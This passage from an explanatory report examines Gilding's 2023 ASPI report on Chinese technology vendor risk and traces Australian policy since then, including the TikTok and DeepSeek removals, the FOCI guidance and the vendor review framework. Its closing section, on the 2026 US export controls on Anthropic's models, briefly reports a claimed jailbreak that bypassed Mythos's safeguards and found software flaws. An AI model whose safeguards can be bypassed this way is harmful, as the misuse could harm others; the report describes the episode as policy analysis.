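However, if the team may send any update it likes, it will succeed against almost every connected product, and the results will depend heavily on where customers have installed the product, which the audit has already recorded. The team will mainly contribute its judgement about how much effort an operation would take and how far it would reach. Some of Gilding's TikTok questions also depend on current software, and a newly discovered flaw in a phone could change the answer overnight, so governments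 would have to keep repeating even a test that found nothing wrong.

Updates can change a vendor's software after it is approved, so a government should also put more trust in safeguards the customer controls. A port can cut its cranes off from outside networks, supervise every update and keep spare control systems. ASD couldn't isolate 5G in this way, because a phone network has to stay connected to work. Even for cranes, an undisclosed modem would get around isolation, and a port that refused remote maintenance would have to pay for engineers to visit.

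### Components and shared data

A ban on finished products can miss Chinese parts inside other companies' products. A European crane might contain a modem that its Chinese maker can update, which a list of crane manufacturers wouldn't reveal. MITRE therefore recommends identifying the crane components that depend on Chinese products. Counting every Chinese part would be impractical and unnecessary, since a motor or a steel beam can't receive instructions from Beijing. An audit could concentrate on parts that communicate with the outside world or run software that someone else can change.

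Fixing a troublesome component can take years after it is found. Huawei's equipment in Britain relied on another company's operating system, which was going out of mainstream support. Britain's cybersecurity agency, not Huawei, identified the problem, and repairs in the networks took 18 months to begin. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to fix.

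A country can be exposed to risk by products that other countries use. LOGINK is a Chinese government platform through which ports and freight companies exchange documents and track cargo. MITRE describes a 2022 partnership that would give China access to data from 70 ports and ten airports, and notes that LOGINK would still operate in several countries if the United States banned it. Even if a government kept the platform out of its own ports, its military cargo could still be visible at the other end of the voyage, and a purely national audit would miss this.

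### Testing the device or judging the vendor

Bernot and Smith (2023), in *Understanding the risks of China-made CCTV surveillance cameras in Australia*, put less emphasis on where a product comes from. They summarise the usual concerns about Hikvision and Dahua cameras: the manufacturers' links with the Communist Party, the cameras' security weaknesses, and sales in Xinjiang, a region with a record of human rights violations. They accept that Australian governments are free to remove the cameras but advise against overt politicisation. They would rather see more effort go into assessing the security of all internet-connected devices that collect information, and regulating them in the interests of individuals as well as the nation.

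Gilding also wants evidence before bans, but the two approaches would catch different things. Device testing can find weak passwords and unrepaired flaws in cameras from any country, which any criminal could exploit. It gives little warning of a government order to a company whose cameras have passed. Judging the vendor addresses that risk but won't help the owner of a badly secured Korean camera. Governments could sensibly require basic security from every connected camera and apply Gilding's test only at sites where a foreign state would have enough reason to spy. Neither method deals with the sales in Xinjiang, which are an ethical reason to avoid the companies. A government that removes cameras for that reason should say so rather than present the decision as a security finding.

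## How was the report received, and what has Australia done since?

Gilding's report received some press coverage when it came out but little public discussion afterwards. Giannini, writing for the Australian Associated Press, presented it as a call to regulate AI before foreign powers turned it into a weapon. He reported Gilding's warning that a blanket ban would be costly, but described the audit, the red team and regulation as three possible solutions, whereas Gilding meant them as successive steps. The Register quoted the comparison with 5G and the suggestion that India might regulate more strictly. In early August, Democracy Digest, a blog of the National Endowment for Democracy in Washington, quoted Gilding's summary alongside comments on deepfakes, targeted advertising and misinformation, which his report mostly leaves out.

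Giannini quoted only Gilding, and Democracy Digest added no criticism of him. Detailed rebuttals and mentions in parliamentary inquiries are hard to find. A 2025 study by Bassi and colleagues links to the report, but Gilding co-wrote that study. The report's influence is therefore hard to judge. Officials may well have read it without citing it, but few outsiders seem to have tested its argument closely.

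Another ASPI report from 2023, which ranked countries by their research in critical technologies and found China dominant, drew sharper criticism. In April 2023, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney argued in the Australia-China Relations Institute's *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality* that leading in published research does not mean leading in innovation. ASPI's rankings relied on citations, which favour large organisations that cite themselves, and industry uses less than 4% of Chinese universities' research. Zhang also feared that ASPI's recommendations would help split the world's researchers into blocs.

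Gilding's argument depends on how many Chinese products a country uses, not on who leads in research, so her objection to the rankings doesn't affect it. Her worry about fragmentation is more relevant, but he partly shared it, since one of his reasons for opposing a general ban was its effect on research.

### Australian measures since 2023

The Australian government can order its own agencies to remove a product, but it has mostly advised private companies and imposed general duties on those that run critical infrastructure.

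The orders to agencies are binding directions from the head of the Department of Home Affairs under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's security rules for itself. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* dates the TikTok direction to 4 April 2023, almost four months before Gilding's report. According to Bassi and colleagues, the directions bind nearly 100 departments and agencies but are only best practice for about 90 other federal bodies and companies. Australia Post and the public broadcaster ABC are among the bodies that aren't bound, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*.

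The Australian Government made a broader commitment in November 2023, when its *2023–2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy* promised a framework for assessing the national security risks of vendors' products and services, both those already in the economy and those entering it. The government would use the framework to help companies make better purchasing decisions, and would consult them on ways to limit the sale of insecure products. The commitment had no legal force of its own.

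The strategy appeared four months after Gilding's report and has much in common with it, but there is no evidence that the report led to the strategy. The Minister for Home Affairs' *New framework to address technology security risks* (2024), which announced the finished framework, traced it to the strategy and did not mention ASPI. Australian officials had been working on vendor risk since the 5G decision, which Gilding had helped to shape, so the report and the strategy may be similar because both grew out of that decision.

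Three more binding directions followed on 8 July 2024, as the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2024) records. The first told agencies to look for signs of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when buying and maintaining technology, and to manage and report the risks. The second told them to take stock of their internet-facing systems. The third required agencies that use platforms for sharing cyber threat intelligence to share that information with ASD. The government had used this power only once before, against TikTok, according to *New foreign interference and cyber risk requirements*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz.

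In late 2024, parliament strengthened the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. Owners of critical infrastructure already had to keep a written risk-management program, and since 2023 it has had to cover deliberate interference with their supply chains. Bassi and colleagues report that the reforms extended the Act's duties to business-critical data systems and let regulators require an owner to fix a "seriously deficient" program when it endangers national security or the country's stability. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, supported the change by quoting the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency, who thought foreign powers would most likely prepare for sabotage by planting malicious code.

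This power has legal force, but it applies to the owner's planning and not directly to the vendor. Under the telecommunications law behind the 5G decision, a minister could order carriers not to use certain equipment. The 2024 reforms leave more to the operator, so a port could presumably keep its Chinese cranes if it had a credible plan for their failure or misuse.

The government announced the promised Technology Vendor Review Framework on 20 December 2024. It creates no new legal powers, and the Department of Home Affairs' *Technology Vendor Review Framework* states that the government did not set it up to ban vendors or target particular countries. Officials start with a preliminary risk analysis to decide which products, vendors or classes of technology to review. They consider where and how widely customers use a product, and whether it has privileged access to sensitive systems or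 collects a lot of sensitive data. The department's *Factsheet* states that Home Affairs then leads a review of the market, the security risks and possible safeguards, and may consult users and vendors. Some findings will shape government policy and others will become technical guidance.

Six weeks later, on 4 February 2025, Home Affairs ordered agencies to remove all DeepSeek products, apps and web services. Burke called them an "unacceptable risk" to government technology, Reuters reported in *Australia bans DeepSeek on government devices citing security concerns* (2025). The order cited DeepSeek's extensive data collection and the exposure of that data to extrajudicial directions, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Ministers had used the same concern about extrajudicial directions against 5G vendors in 2018. It applies much more to DeepSeek's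 online service than to a copy of its model on an agency's own computers. On 21 February a similar order required agencies to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company.

In March 2025 the Department of Home Affairs issued its *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI) Risk Assessment Guidance* to help organisations assess vendors themselves. The guidance is voluntary and includes optional contract clauses. Organisations start with a questionnaire that takes 60 to 90 minutes. If it indicates a problem, they do a fuller assessment, which weighs the danger posed by the vendor's home jurisdiction against the organisation's own exposure. Possible responses include technical controls, extra obligations on the vendor and a second supplier from another country. If nothing else works, Home Affairs recommends excluding the vendor or replacing its product.

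The guidance was originally advisory, but by July 2025 federal agencies had to follow it when they bought technology that would handle official or classified information, according to Pollock (2025), in *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement*. A direction of 22 October 2025 replaced product-by-product orders with a common standard that includes a Deny List. Agencies had until 31 October to remove everything on the list, although they could seek exemptions for legitimate business reasons. From February 2026 they also had to have policies to consider sharing their risk assessments, as described in Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025). Sharing could save dozens of agencies from investigating the same vendor separately.

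### How the policy compares with Gilding's three steps

Australia's approach is broadly similar to the report's in that it assesses products by risk, concentrates on sensitive uses and prefers a range of safeguards to a general ban. Like Gilding, Home Affairs says a vendor can come under foreign control through direct ownership, the laws of its home country or outside influence such as membership of a political party.

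The 2024 stocktake is the closest match to the audit Gilding proposed, but it covers only internet-facing systems in federal agencies, while he wanted to know what the whole country depended on. The vendor framework has that wider scope, and two of its published risk factors, where a product is used and how common it is, resemble his questions about criticality and scale. But the published factors don't include how easily users could replace a product or how it might affect democratic debate.

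Home Affairs has not described anything that clearly corresponds to the red team. A national security assessment could include specialists who work out what they could do in the vendor's position, and ASD would be well placed to supply them. But it could also be a desk study of ownership and foreign law, without the operational experience Gilding wanted.

Australia has used most of the range of regulatory measures Gilding proposed, but unevenly. Government agencies face outright prohibitions, while private companies mostly get guidance. Bassi and colleagues expect that the government will not ban companies outright from using foreign vendors. The minister's 2024 announcement also mentioned a law that enables mandatory security standards for smart devices, which are closer to Bernot and Smith's approach than to Gilding's.

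The clearest difference is that Gilding put the Chinese state at the centre of his case, while Home Affairs avoids naming China and uses criteria that could apply to any country. This is partly diplomacy, since TikTok and DeepSeek were the first two products that agencies had to remove. But Home Affairs has also issued directions about products from the Russian company Kaspersky and, in February 2026, network equipment from the American company Cisco. Agencies had to find the Cisco equipment, update it and check whether anyone had broken in, but they could keep using it because Cisco could fix the flaw. They had to remove DeepSeek because a foreign government might give the company orders, which an update can't prevent.

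Much of the framework is secret. Home Affairs says it has drawn up the definitions, thresholds and criteria that Gilding's report lacked, but it won't publish them and doesn't intend to release the reviews. It argues that secrecy protects national security information and the integrity of the process. That is a good reason to withhold details of how an attacker might exploit a product, but a weaker one for withholding the general criteria, since outsiders can't tell whether officials treat similar vendors alike or whether the framework has led to any restrictions.

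### ASPI's assessment in 2025

In November 2025, Bassi, Gilding and colleagues credited the government with acting early, firmly and repeatedly to protect its own systems, and called the FOCI guidance sensible and realistic. They also found that Australia had become more cautious since 2018. China's response to the 5G ban had shown that such decisions carry economic costs, and Australian businesses still saw China mainly as an opportunity while security agencies saw a growing threat. The government therefore preferred quieter measures short of general bans.

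Their main reservation concerns infrastructure. Under a 2022 law, Japan's government can screen essential services' plans for new equipment or maintenance arrangements before they go ahead. Australia leaves the first judgement to operators, which is more flexible but depends on them applying the rules consistently. It can also reveal a problem only after the equipment is in place and costly to replace.

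A companion article, The Strategist's *Building trust into tech*, lists more specific gaps. Australians widely use routers and other connected devices that lack long-term security support. Foreign drones photograph farms, energy facilities and freight centres, and critical infrastructure still contains software not designed for outside inspection. ASPI proposed assessing vendors on ownership, operational control, access and legal authority, with stricter requirements for more sensitive systems. Its principles would apply to vendors from every country, a noticeable change from the 2023 report, although China remains the main concern of the 2025 study.

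ASPI also accepts some secrecy. Bassi and colleagues found that governments could more easily keep individual decisions quiet when their principles were public and clear. Australia has followed only part of that advice, because it has published the general ideas in its FOCI guidance but not the criteria for its own reviews. The assessment is well informed but not independent, since Gilding helped judge policies that resemble his own proposals.

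### Suppliers from friendly countries

In June 2026 Australians lost access to two advanced AI models when their closest ally, the United States, restricted their export. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. The controls covered everywhere outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that the government acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (bypassed its safeguards).

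In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the danger justified the order. The company had seen the suspected technique find only a few minor flaws, all already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic still complied, and because it could not reliably check its customers' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost access within hours, with no warning or backup plan, according to Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (2026).

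Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos initially returned only to selected American organisations, and Australian agencies still lacked access in early July, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its security commitments (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

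On 5 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published guidance, written with the Australian Institute of Company Directors, that advises company boards to assess how far they rely on particular AI vendors and what risks foreign ownership, control or influence might bring. The guidance names no country, but it clearly covers American suppliers, since American companies develop nearly all the leading models. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* points out that it followed the American order but gives no particular reason for the advice, so the order may or may not have prompted it.

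Gilding's test for a hostile supplier would not have flagged Anthropic. The United States could cut Australians off, but it showed no intent to harm them. Its stated concern was misuse of the models, and Americans lost access too. A red team looking for espionage or sabotage by an adversary would have missed this risk. For a friendly supplier, a more useful exercise would be to switch the service off for a day and see which work stops.

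A hospital that loses a system it depends on has the same problem whatever the motive, so Gilding's audit questions about how much people rely on a product, and what could replace it, also apply to American AI. The answers will vary a good deal. Home Affairs has told agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to defend their networks and should put basic security first (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, argues that less capable models will leave Australia at a disadvantage against adversaries with better ones. Both can be right, since an agency may be able to protect itself adequately today while the country falls behind over several years.

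Backup suppliers are harder to arrange for AI than for cranes. A company that uses both Anthropic and OpenAI is protected if one fails, but a single US government order could apply to both. OpenAI had also limited the release of its latest model at the US government's request that June. A backup that avoids this risk has to come from outside US government control or run on the customer's own machines. Merchant notes that even Australia's planned cloud service for top-secret data will depend on one American company, Amazon Web Services, and that no other platform is ready for data that secret.

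Australian analysts disagree about what to do. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) calls for domestic control of the capabilities the country cannot do without. Merchant thinks Australia has no realistic way to build leading models itself and should instead negotiate firm promises of access to them, using assets such as critical minerals as leverage. Such promises would help, although an American government with a serious security concern might still break them.

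Downloaded open-weight models offer some protection against an American cut-off, since no government can switch off a copy already running on an Australian computer. But they trail the best American models and become outdated unless developers keep releasing new ones. Chinese companies also make many of the strongest open-weight models, so an organisation's most capable backup may have the political slant and security weaknesses that researchers have found in Chinese models.
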